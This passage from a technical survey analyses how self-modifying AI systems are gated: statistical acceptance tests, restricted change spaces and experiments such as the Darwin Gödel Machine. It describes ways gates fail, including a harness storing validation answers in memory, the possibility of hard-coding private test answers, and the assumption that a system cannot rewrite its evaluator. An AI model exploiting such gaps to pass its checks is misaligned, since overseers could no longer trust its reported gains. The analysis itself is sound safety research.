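| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Whole-run limit | 2.8 | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |

The rate that fell from 45.59% to 2.78% counts every accepted update that failed to raise the score on 300 separate test tasks, including small losses and ties. This count is stricter than the one TRUST limits. PACE did slightly better on it than TRUST, but the published averages and standard errors imply that such updates occurred in only two of TRUST's 30 runs and one of PACE's. TRUST had a clearer advantage in accepting more of the real improvements, and its final gain was larger than PACE's in all six combinations. The greedy gate finished ahead of TRUST in two of them.

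The starting harness also contained planted faults, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title on the page. Repairing these faults produced large gains, so a run could end with a high score even if its gate rejected most improvements.

The poor result for the whole-run limit reflects the small sample more than the principle. With 40 tasks, its simpler test could accept a candidate in the first round only if the measured gain exceeded about 32 points, and in the thirtieth round only if it exceeded 52. The thresholds were this high even with a total error budget of 50%, far looser than the usual 5%.

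### Testing the assumption about reused tasks

TRUST draws from the same 200 tasks in every round and corrects for this reuse by requiring better results as earlier rounds use more of the pool. At the default setting, the theorem assumes that a candidate whose true loss is 10 points still loses at least 8 points on average on previously used tasks.

An edit that violates this assumption is easy to construct. The harness can add up to three past tasks, with their answers, to its memory in a single edit. Suppose that after the first round a candidate stores three tasks that the incumbent got wrong and loses 10 points on all other tasks. On the 40 tasks from the first round, the three new successes offset most of the losses, so the average loss is 1.75 points instead of 10.

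The damage in this example is limited because only about a fifth of the tasks in the second round come from the first. The average loss over the whole batch is therefore about 8.4 points, whereas the correction allows for 9.6. By a rough calculation, this raises the limit on the chance of a false acceptance in that round by about a quarter. Once all 200 tasks have been used, the same edit would lose about 8.4 points on them, which satisfies the assumption. A system that could store more answers at once would cause a larger error.

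Gao and colleagues provide evidence that the bias can be severe. In a stress test with a greedy gate, the system used the same 20 tasks to invent and judge edits. After ten rounds, the validation score rose by 24.4 points on average, while the score on separate tasks fell by 2.2. One edit stored the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. It corrected that answer but also made the harness select different passages for other questions that mentioned albums. On 100 test questions, 13 scores fell and none rose.

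Some of the gap in the stress test comes from the greedy gate keeping lucky results, so the gap does not measure the exact quantity in the assumption. Nobody has measured that quantity, and Gao and colleagues leave open how to choose the correction from data. When they removed the correction, the average share of accepted updates that did not improve rose from 10% to 23% in one setting. Tripling it reduced the share to zero but cut the gain from 11.6 points to 7.1. With five runs per setting, these figures are too uncertain to identify the right value.

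### Losses below the margin

Many losses just below the margin can add up without breaking TRUST's guarantee. Five accepted updates that each lose 9 points would lower performance by 45 points in total, but the false evolution rate with a 10-point margin would still be zero.

Small samples make this case unlikely. With 40 fresh tasks and a permitted error of 1%, the gate can hardly distinguish a 9-point loss from a 10-point one, so it accepts a candidate with either loss at most about 1.2% of the time. Losses of one or two points pass more easily. Larger samples remove this protection. After about 10,000 tasks, the gate will usually accept a candidate that loses 9% of tasks and ties on the rest, because there is enough evidence that the loss is below 10 points.

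Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the expected final gain. Let P be the expected sum of the gains of all the improving candidates that the system proposes, and n the number of tasks per round. Then

expected final gain ≥ (1 − e^(−κn)) × P − M − L.

M is the expected total loss from accepted updates, counting at most ε for each. L is a limit on the losses beyond ε, which the error budget keeps small, but M has no such limit. In the example with five updates, M is 45 points. The bound accounts for this accumulated loss but does not prevent it, so the guaranteed gain can be negative.

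The first term is also weak. Its constant κ depends on the size of the bets. Of the four bet sizes in the experiments, only the smallest meets the theorem's conditions at a 10-point margin, and it makes κ about 0.00006. With 40 tasks per round, the bound would then guarantee about 0.25% of P, and guaranteeing half of P would take around 11,000. The theorem also requires a sufficiently large sample and a pool far larger than each batch. The good benchmark results therefore do not follow from the theorem.

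The experiments suggest that the margin matters a great deal. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gate accepted no updates with a margin of zero. Raising the margin from 10 to 15 points left the final gain unchanged at 11.6 points, but the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement rose from 10% to 58%, and the largest fall during a run rose from 0.02 points to 5.33.

A gate could adopt the BAC policy's remedy, which TRUST lacks, by also requiring each candidate to be within the margin of the best earlier version. The total loss could then exceed the margin only through a statistical error. The developer would have to keep the earlier versions and run them on the new tasks, which takes more computation.

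### Gains on failed tasks and losses on the rest

Many systems propose edits in response to tasks that they failed, so the main danger is that a repair breaks something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out how large the repair has to be. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Let G be the improvement on failed tasks, measured as a share of all tasks, and δ the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks that the incumbent gets right (in this theory δ no longer stands for an error budget). In the worst case every change on those tasks is a loss, so the population score must rise if

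G > (1 − Z) × δ.

Suppose the incumbent fails 30% of tasks and performance on the other 70% changes by two points on average. The possible loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, so G, which is a share of all tasks, must exceed 1.4 points. Out of 1,000 tasks, the candidate could break up to 14 of the 700 the incumbent passed, so it would have to repair at least 15 of the 300 it failed, or 5% of them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a smaller repair would be enough if some of the changes on the 700 tasks were gains. The condition also protects only the average, so the 14 broken tasks could all belong to one user.

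A gate has only estimates of these quantities. The paper's Two-Gate rule requires the estimated G to reach a threshold τ and the estimated change on successful tasks to stay within δ. It then subtracts the possible errors:

guaranteed gain = τ − e_G − (1 − Z + e_Z) × (δ + e_δ),

where Z is now the estimated failure rate and each e is the largest error expected in an estimate. The gate accepts the candidate only if the result is positive. In the example, with τ at four points and each error at one point, the result is 4 − 1 − 0.71 × 3, or about 0.9 points. Without the errors it would have been 2.6.

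If the error probabilities of all the steps sum to at most 5%, then with 95% probability the total gain over the run is at least the sum of these guaranteed gains, by the same union bound as in the Statistical Gödel Machine. Losses cannot accumulate as they can under TRUST, because the gate never accepts an update whose guaranteed gain is negative. After each adoption, the developer has to collect new data on the incumbent's successes and failures. If the distribution of tasks changes during the run, the guarantee shrinks by the total amount of change.

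### A ceiling that depends on the gate

The Two-Gate rule stops working before the system is perfect. A candidate cannot improve by more than the incumbent's remaining shortfall, and the rule requires that improvement to cover the full permitted loss as well as the measurement errors. Cai and colleagues show that the rule can accept nothing once the incumbent's score reaches

1 − (1 − Z) × δ − e,

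where e combines the errors. If each task is simply right or wrong, the score is 1 − Z. With δ at two points and perfect measurement, the ceiling is then a score of about 98%. With a combined error of five points, it falls to about 93%.

Improvement may still be possible above that score. Suppose an incumbent solves 99% of tasks, and a candidate solves all of those plus half of the rest. The Two-Gate rule rejects this candidate because it counts the full permitted loss against every candidate. The alternative Measured-margin rule counts only a candidate's own estimated losses plus the possible error, so it can accept this one if the measurements are precise enough.

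That precision takes more evaluations as the score rises. Let u be the remaining distance from a perfect score. In the case Cai and colleagues analyse, it is enough for the number of tasks and the number of runs on each task to both grow roughly with 1/u². Halving u then takes about four times as many tasks and four times as many runs on each, or about 16 times as many evaluations. They also prove that, in the worst case, any reliable test needs at least Z/(10u) runs of the candidate on average. This lower bound is only three runs when Z is 0.3 and u is 0.01, but it matters because it grows as u shrinks.

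Even far below the ceiling, a gate can also have too little evidence to accept a good edit. Cai and colleagues generated 288 edits to a harness for data-science programming problems and judged them on 48 validation tasks for each of four starting contexts. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of the edits from each of three methods met the target, but the gate accepted only two of the 288. Meeting the target did not prove an overall gain, because the target allowed large changes on successful tasks. But when they retested three of the most promising edits, one that the gate had rejected raised the overall score on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence. The original validation had estimated its improvement on failed tasks at 14.6 points, but with 48 tasks the lower bound was only 3.8 points, and the gate required 5.

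## Restricting which changes the system may make

A gate that relies on sampled tasks needs evidence for every candidate, and it needs more as the run goes on. A developer can avoid some of this work by limiting what the system may change. If every permitted change has a certain property, the developer can prove this once for the whole set, and the gate only has to check that a candidate is in the set. With interval networks, for example, one proof covers every choice of weights within fixed ranges. Other restrictions limit how a network may grow, how large a step it may take, which predictors it can ever use, or how far it may move from a version that passed a full check.

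### Growing a network without changing its outputs

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, describe a way to enlarge a network that leaves every output the same. To widen a layer, the developer copies a hidden unit together with its incoming weights, then divides the outgoing weights between the two copies. Suppose a unit computes relu(2x − 1) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. After the change, two identical units each have an outgoing weight of 1.5:

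1.5 × relu(2x − 1) + 1.5 × relu(2x − 1) = 3 × relu(2x − 1).

The larger network gives the same output as the old one for every input x, apart from tiny rounding differences. It therefore has no negative flips and keeps every property of the old outputs, and nobody has to run a test or a verifier. To make a network deeper, the developer inserts a layer that passes its input through unchanged. This works with ReLU units because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. It does not work with some older units, such as the sigmoid, which would change the values passing through the new layer.

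The guarantee of identical outputs ends when training resumes, and it may have to end slightly earlier so that the copied units can diverge. Two identical units that receive identical updates would stay identical, and the extra unit would add nothing. Some training methods switch units off at random, which is enough to make the copies diverge. For other methods, Chen and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to the copied weights, after which the outputs match only approximately. With plain gradient descent, a developer could instead split the outgoing weight unequally, for instance dividing a weight of 3 into 1 and 2. The output stays exactly the same, but the copies receive updates of different sizes.

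In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 30% of the usual number of weights in most layers, widened it to full size and continued training. It reached the same final accuracy as a full-sized network trained from a random start, but sooner. They describe later changes as guaranteed improvements "so long as each local step is an improvement". A gate still has to check that condition, because the method removes the risk from the growth step but not from training.

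### Small steps for a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. Training changes the policy to raise its expected total reward, η, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.

A developer can partly judge a candidate policy from the incumbent's runs. The advantage of an action is the extra reward expected if the incumbent took that action once and then carried on as usual. A candidate that favours high-advantage actions looks better, but it will also reach different states, where the advantage estimates may not apply. *Safe Policy Iteration* justifies small steps on the grounds that similar policies lead to similar states, so the old estimates remain informative.

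Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of a new policy into the old one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), by John Schulman and colleagues, extended their improvement bound to any pair of policies. In the form that *Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) sets out, it is

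η(candidate) ≥ η(incumbent) + G − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

G is the total discounted advantage of the candidate's actions, averaged over the states that the incumbent visits. ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The step size α is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.

1. In any state, one can pair the random choices of the two policies so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − α.
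2. The incumbent's own actions have an average advantage of zero. The candidate's average advantage in any state is therefore at most 2αε in size.
3. The chance that the two policies have taken different actions before step t is at most αt. If they have, the estimate for step t can be wrong by up to twice 2αε, so the expected error at that step is at most 4εα²t.
4. Weighting the error at each step by γ^t and adding up all the steps gives the penalty, because the sum of t × γ^t is γ/(1 − γ)².

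With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is 0.036. By step 2, G can be at most 2αε/(1 − γ), or 0.2. This is larger than the penalty, so a good candidate can have a guaranteed improvement. The penalty grows in proportion to α², while the possible gain grows in proportion to α.

| γ | Step α | Penalty | Largest possible G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2 |
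| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.96 | 2 |

Once α exceeds (1 − γ)/(2γ), the bound cannot guarantee an improvement for any candidate. That limit is about 5.6% when γ is 0.9 and 0.5% when γ is 0.99.

Working algorithms take larger steps than this. TRPO, the practical method in Schulman and colleagues' paper, replaces the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. A KL divergence of d implies that α is at most √(d/2), so a limit of 0.01 allows α to reach about 7%. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that TRPO limits the average divergence over states because nobody has a clear way to calculate the largest. A state that accounts for one visit in 1,000 could then have a divergence of nearly 10, which allows the policy to behave completely differently there. TRPO also estimates the advantages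 from a finite number of runs.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that a limit on the average still supports a weaker guarantee, a bound on how much performance can fall. In the version from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the loss is at most

√(2d) × γε′/(1 − γ)²,

where ε′ is the largest average advantage that the candidate has in any state, ignoring its sign. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 12.7ε′. But no candidate can lose more than ε′/(1 − γ), or 10ε′, whatever the size of the step, so in this case the guarantee adds nothing. It starts to help when d is below about 0.006. The paper also reports that trust-region steps usually do improve performance. That is experimental evidence, and it supports the method much better than the bound does at these step sizes.

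The same gap remains in recent work. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses the bound to motivate methods for training language models. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), the bound concerns the largest divergence over all prompts, but the algorithm's optimization problem limits the average. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) addresses a related gap by proposing a variant of conservative policy iteration that is meant to keep its guarantee at each step when a neural network or another approximation replaces an exact table of values. Earlier versions lost the guarantee in that case. Even the exact guarantee concerns expected reward, so an improved policy can still fail in states that the old one handled well.

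### A cap on the predictors a system can reach

A system that may enlarge itself without limit can eventually fit any finite set of examples, including random ones. In learning theory, the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, is a measure of this flexibility. A family of yes/no classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every way to label them, some classifier in the family produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters.

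Suppose a system labels numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial of degree d. Such polynomials can take any chosen values at d + 1 points, so they can produce every possible labelling of d + 1 inputs. They cannot do this for d + 2 inputs, because alternating labels would require d + 1 changes of sign and a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. The VC dimension is therefore d + 1.

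*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses this example to separate two kinds of self-modification. Switching to a different training algorithm changes how the system searches the same family of predictors, while raising the degree adds new predictors. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the training data, so a system that judges itself by that fit may keep raising it. Given 20 numbers with labels from coin tosses, it could reach degree 19 and fit every label, but it would be right only half the time on new numbers. Capping the degree at 5 would hold the VC dimension at 6.

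Wang and colleagues' main theorem concerns the reachable family, which contains every predictor the system could come to use under its own rule for changing itself. They prove that learning is possible if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. Learning is possible here if, for any chosen accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough for every distribution. When the VC dimension is finite, the scores on a large enough sample are close to the population scores for all members of the family at once. A family with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size. For any number of examples, there is then some distribution spread over a much larger shattered set, and the labels in the sample give no information about the labels of the other inputs.

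A limit must cover all the versions a system can reach, taken together, because limiting each version separately is not enough. Suppose each version contains a single classifier that answers "yes" to the whole numbers on a fixed finite list and "no" to everything else. A single classifier cannot label any input both ways, so each version has a VC dimension of zero. But if the system can move to a version with any finite list, the reachable classifiers together can label any finite set of numbers in any way, so their VC dimension is infinite. Allowing at most k entries per list would reduce it to k. A harness that stores answers in its memory resembles this case, because each harness is one predictor but the set of all possible memories is enormous.

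Wang and colleagues build a gate on this result. (It shares the name Two-Gate with the rule of Cai and colleagues but works differently.) The developer first fixes a family with a VC dimension of at most K, before anyone looks at the validation data. The gate accepts a candidate only if

- all the predictors that the candidate can choose from lie inside that family, and
- its validation error is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2e + τ.

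With high probability, e bounds the gap between validation error and true error for every member of the family at once. When this bound holds, an accepted candidate's true error is at most its validation error plus e, which is at most the incumbent's validation error minus (e + τ). That is at most the incumbent's true error minus τ, so every accepted update lowers the true error by at least τ.

The system may reuse the same validation set any number of times, because e covers every predictor it could submit. The number of accepted updates is also limited. If the starting error is 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 updates. The guarantee holds only if the system cannot rewrite the gate, as with the protected evaluator in the Statistical Gödel Machine.

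For large networks, the cap would have to be too high to be useful. The error e is roughly √(K/n) for n validation tasks, ignoring constants. With K = 1,000, an error of one percentage point requires about ten million tasks. The VC dimension of a ReLU network can exceed its number of weights, so a network with a billion weights could need more than 10^13 tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks often perform far better on new data than worst-case bounds predict. Their theorem shows when a guarantee for every distribution is available, but a system without that guarantee may still learn well from the data it encounters.

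The infinite case is also an idealisation. A system that fits in N bits of memory can represent at most 2^N different predictors, so its VC dimension is at most N. On a real machine, the question is how large K is compared with the available data.

Wang and colleagues prove another result for a system that keeps its family fixed but changes how it trains. It limits the total of all learning rates over the run, M. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the weights, its gradient has length at most H, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit. With m training examples, the true error exceeds the training error on average by at most

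(2LH/m) × M × e^(βM),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With L, H and β all equal to 1 and 10,000 examples, M = 1 gives a gap of at most 0.05 percentage points. M = 10 gives a bound of 44, which means nothing for an error that cannot exceed 1. The result also excludes schedules that respond to individual training examples, so it would not cover a system that adjusts its learning rate after seeing how training is going.

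### Choosing from a fixed menu

The simplest way to limit which systems self-modification can produce is to restrict it to a finite list of options. In architecture search, a computer trains many arrangements of layers and connections and keeps the one with the best validation score. NAS-Bench-201, a public benchmark from 2020, contains 15,625 architectures, because each of six connections can use any of five operations.

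Suppose a developer trains one network for each architecture without consulting the validation set. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the number of validation tasks needed to measure all N networks to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, is

n = ln(2N/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²).

For 15,625 networks this is about 67,000 tasks, compared with 18,000 for a single network. The guarantee covers all 15,625 networks, so the search can look up their scores in any order and use each score to choose the next architecture.

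There are many more possible changes when the system writes text. If it can write any ten-token instruction from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives about 590,000 tasks. For a 1,000-token instruction, it gives 58 million. Keeping instructions short is therefore a statistical safeguard, although a system may need long instructions to do its job.

The benefit of a fixed set of allowed changes disappears if the system can add to the set after seeing the scores. Wang and colleagues point out, in discussing the search for training settings, that ordinary validation works when the candidates come from a set fixed in advance, but that a self-modifying system may change the set.

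### A ball around a verified system

A developer who has thoroughly checked one version of a system may want to permit any change too small to undo the result. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) works this out for a network that steers a robot past obstacles. A simulator first runs the current network in a fixed set of scenarios, each with a start and a target. Let m be the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle in those runs. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the path, so that changing the weights by a distance s moves the robot by at most L × s at any moment.

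If s is less than m/L, the robot moves by less than m and still misses every obstacle. Every set of weights within the radius

r = m/L

is therefore safe in those scenarios. The gate only has to calculate the distance between the old and new weights. In one experiment in the companion paper, by Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the radius was 0.0073. Checking a distance took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation.

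Weights inside the ball do not need to be tested separately, but the guarantee applies only to the inputs already tested. If the simulator covered 100 pairs of starts and targets, the guarantee covers those 100 pairs. A search guided by estimated gradients found a version that performed about 3% better, but the ball also contains worse controllers, so being inside it does not ensure that a candidate is an improvement.

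The guarantee depends on L, which in that experiment was estimated rather than proved, as 2.5 times the largest rate of change in 300 trial changes. Scrivens also calculated bounds from the network's equations. For a controller with 240 weights, the proved safe radius was 0.0021, about 12 times smaller than the estimate. For one with 17,408 weights, it was 0.00003, about 800 times smaller than the estimate. Restricting which weights may change can enlarge the safe radius. In the 240-weight controller, the estimated radius was 37 times larger when only the time constants, which set how quickly the units respond, could change than when all the weights could.

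### The theorem against classifier gates

Scrivens contrasts the ball with gates that classify candidates as safe or unsafe from some measurement of them. Let a be the probability that a gate accepts an unsafe candidate and b the probability that it accepts a safe one. If the measurements of safe and unsafe candidates overlap, a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe ones. Under a condition on the amount of overlap, the theorem states that

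b ≤ C × a^β, for a constant C and a power β below 1.

If a falls fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite, for instance as 1/k² at step k, then by the formula the sum of b is finite too. The expected number of good updates is therefore finite, even if the system runs forever.

Suppose the measurements follow two normal curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe candidates can then accept at most about 9% of safe ones, and a gate that accepts only 0.01% of unsafe candidates can accept at most 0.3% of safe ones. Scrivens calculates that over a million steps, with one expected false acceptance in total, the best possible gate would accept about 87 safe candidates if every candidate were safe. Scrivens also states that the infinite version of the theorem can fail if a decreases only slightly faster than 1/k.

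The assumption of fixed overlap matters far more than this exception. A gate that runs each candidate on tasks can draw more tasks, and the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of tasks. If the gate uses the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule with a total error budget of 5%, the probability of any false acceptance in the whole run stays below 5%. To keep an 80% chance of accepting candidates whose true gain is always at least some fixed amount, the curves must be about 2.8 standard deviations apart at the first attempt and 8.3 at the millionth, so the millionth attempt needs about nine times as many tasks as the first.

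This does not contradict the theorem, because such a gate breaks its assumption. Scrivens extends the result to curves that change over time, but only if there is a fixed limit on how much easier they become to tell apart, and sampling more tasks eventually exceeds any such limit. The gate needs many tasks, especially if the gains shrink as the system improves or the property concerns rare failures, but it is still possible.

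The overlap between safe and unsafe candidates depends on what a gate measures. A rule that accepts only candidates inside the ball, meaning those within a certain distance of the incumbent, is also a classifier, with distance as its measurement. The ball contains no unsafe candidates, so the rule never accepts one, and the theorem's assumption is false for this measurement. It is therefore more useful to distinguish gates by whether their measurements separate safe from unsafe candidates than by whether they classify or verify.

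Scrivens's experiments do not settle the matter either. He tested 18 classifier gates on a 240-weight controller, and each one either kept accepting unsafe candidates or came to reject nearly everything. Most had to predict safety from the weights or summaries of them after training on 300 to 1,000 labelled examples, which is very hard. Two other gates accepted no unsafe candidates when they could run the full simulation, but Scrivens discounts these results because the gates were in effect repeating the full check.

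The comparison also favours the ball gate because the changes it accepted were smaller than those used to test the classifiers. The classifiers were tested on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight. The ball gate accepted no candidates at that size, but it accepted all 500 when the changes were 30 times smaller.

### The test on GPT-2

Scrivens also applied the method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, using a technique called LoRA. The original weights stayed fixed, and only small added matrices, containing 147,456 numbers in total, could change. A model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. This criterion concerns average performance, so meeting it is little evidence of safety in the ordinary sense.

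The margin of 16.31 divided by the estimated Lipschitz constant of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at half the norm of the parameter vector, which was 2.53. The experiment therefore did not test the radius given by the formula. All 50 random changes within the capped radius were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. By the rule of three, 50 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The eight unsafe changes were all more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the starting parameters. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimated constant was too low.

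Scrivens reports that the gate accepts 35.2% of safe candidates, or 50 of the 142 safe changes in the whole test. This percentage depends on how many points the experiment sampled inside and outside the ball. Sampling 100 points inside and 50 outside would have given a much higher figure for the same gate.

Proved bounds for networks of this kind are much smaller. Scrivens calculates that a provable ball has room for about 3.5 training steps for a model the size of GPT-2 and 2.3 for a model with seven billion weights. Even these figures look too high, because the full derivation multiplies each layer's constant by those of all the later layers, and the published constants leave that factor out.

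### How far a system can travel

When a system reaches the edge of its ball, the developer can run the full check again, calculate a new margin and draw a new ball around the current version. Scrivens calls this ball chaining and says that it allows unbounded improvement. The distance travelled is at most the sum of the radii, so whether it has a limit depends on how fast they shrink. If each radius is half the one before, the system cannot move more than twice the first radius from its starting point, however many balls it uses.

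Both patterns appear in simulations of a robot arm, each with ten balls. Without obstacles, safety meant keeping the average reward above a threshold, so the margin tended to grow as the controller improved. In the run that Scrivens reports in full, the radius grew from 0.074 to 0.78 and the arm's controller travelled a distance of 1.43. With obstacles, the margin shrank as the controller improved, because the best paths ran close to the obstacles.

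| Ball | Average reward | Margin | Radius | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.8 | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.080 |
| 4 | −10.0 | 0.029 | 0.192 | 0.250 |
| 6 | −9.8 | 0.007 | 0.055 | 0.305 |
| 8 | −9.8 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.317 |
| 10 | −9.8 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.319 |

The controller's reward had stopped rising by the sixth ball, and the controller had almost stopped moving by the eighth. Scrivens lists this shrinkage as a limitation. Such shrinkage is likely whenever better performance brings a system closer to what the requirement forbids.

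In one of the five runs with obstacles, the verifier also made six false acceptances in 400 checks. A sound verifier makes none, so the estimated Lipschitz constant must have been too low at some point in that run.

The largest test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, for 200 steps, changing only LoRA matrices. The full check consisted of ten harmful prompts. The model travelled 234 times the radius of a single ball and needed 42 full checks, while the other 158 steps stayed inside a ball. With a stricter check of 50 prompts, 49 steps needed a full check and 20 of those failed. The final model also failed the stricter check, scoring 98% because it failed one of the 50 prompts.

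Scrivens takes the second run as a sign that the method works with any full check, because the share of steps inside a ball hardly changed. But a method that starts from a safe model and accepts only safe steps should not end with an unsafe one. The formula also fits this property poorly, because the share of prompts that a model handles safely can only change in jumps, such as from 100% to 98%, so no finite Lipschitz constant links it to the weights. A developer would need a margin in some quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability of a refusal, and a proof that a large enough value ensures safe behaviour.

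### Boundaries that people set in advance

Designers can also restrict a system by deciding which of its parts may grow. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues, describes a system that starts from a small seed of code and goals. As it gains experience, it builds models of itself and its surroundings, and it improves within boundaries that its designers impose. A prototype learned to hold a spoken dialogue with people by observing others do it. This shows that a system with fixed foundations can learn a complicated task, but it does not provide a bound on how often a new model makes the system worse.

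In medical regulation, a legal document defines which changes are allowed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) explains that the FDA's 2019 proposal for pre-approved updates would require two documents. One lists the types of change the manufacturer plans to make, and the other describes how the manufacturer will keep the device safe and effective after each change.

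In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such documents, now called predetermined change control plans. The agency published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain a program on images from new scanner models, but a version that looks for a different disease would generally need a new submission.

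The guidance also asks manufacturers to consider how the planned changes affect one another and what they do in combination. This is the regulatory counterpart of bounding the union, since two changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Manufacturers largely choose their own acceptance criteria, subject to the agency's review, so a plan with a weak criterion could still allow the gradual deterioration that concerned Feng and colleagues.

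A good criterion for approving updates can become unreliable when the patient population changes. Feng proposes a procedure that uses the results of earlier updates to adjust how readily it approves new ones. The procedure can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss that might represent the cost of referring the patient to a doctor. If this loss is 0.10 and the permitted margin is 0.02, the average loss over the whole period stays below 0.12. The guarantee covers any updates that the manufacturer proposes, but it requires a known limit on how fast the population changes and a correct label for every monitored patient. A procedure that always declined would also satisfy the guarantee, so it does not ensure that patients benefit from the updates.

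### Improvements outside the permitted space

Every restriction excludes some good changes along with the bad ones. If the best classifier needs a polynomial of degree 8, a system capped at degree 5 will never find it. A rule that permits only small steps, each an improvement, can also block a good change that requires several edits. Suppose that a coding agent stores its notes in a slow format, and switching to a faster one requires editing both the part that writes the notes and the part that reads them. Editing either part alone would break the agent's note-taking, so the rule forbids the first edit even though the two together would make the agent faster.

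Developers can reduce this loss by widening the space of allowed changes when progress stops. Function-preserving growth is one safe way, since the larger network starts with the same outputs. But it enlarges the set of models the system can reach, so a validation set that was large enough before may no longer be. Widening the space generally needs its own evidence, because the old guarantee does not cover the newly permitted changes.

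A gate is still needed within the restricted space. The menu of 15,625 architectures includes poor ones, and the degree-5 polynomials include one that is wrong almost everywhere the best one is right. A ball of controllers that all avoid the obstacles includes some that never reach their targets. But if the restriction preserves the critical property, the gate no longer has to test for rare violations of it. It only has to compare average performance, which takes thousands of tasks instead of the millions needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure.

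## Experiments with systems that modify themselves

Most self-modifying systems that researchers have built keep a change, or build on it, because it scored well on a set of tasks, usually the same tasks in every round. Unlike PACE and TRUST, these systems set no limit on the chance of accepting a bad change. Some have improved a great deal anyway, but it is often hard to tell how much of a reported gain would carry over to new tasks.

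### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof in Schmidhuber's design with a benchmark score. The system starts from one coding agent, which consists of a small harness and a language model whose weights stay fixed. The agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The system creates each new agent with the same four-step procedure.

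1. The system draws a parent from an archive, which holds the starting agent and every working agent produced so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, whatever its score.

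The score affects which agents become parents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. A childless agent that solves only 20% gets almost the same weight, so weak agents still have a chance to produce descendants.

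Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best score on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The useful edits included adding a tool that replaces one passage of a file without rewriting the rest, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

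The search used the same 50 Polyglot tasks to choose parents in every round and to pick the winner. On the full benchmark, which includes those 50, the winner solved 30.7%, about seven points less than on the 50 alone. The starting agent had scored almost the same on both sets (14.0% and 14.2%), so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. Picking the best of many agents on a small set probably explains much of the winner's drop. The SWE-bench scores also come from tasks that the search used, 60 for most working agents and 200 for the strongest.

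The tasks could also have influenced the result through the prompt for o1, which included the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. A proposal could in principle have hard-coded the answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and saw no sign of this.

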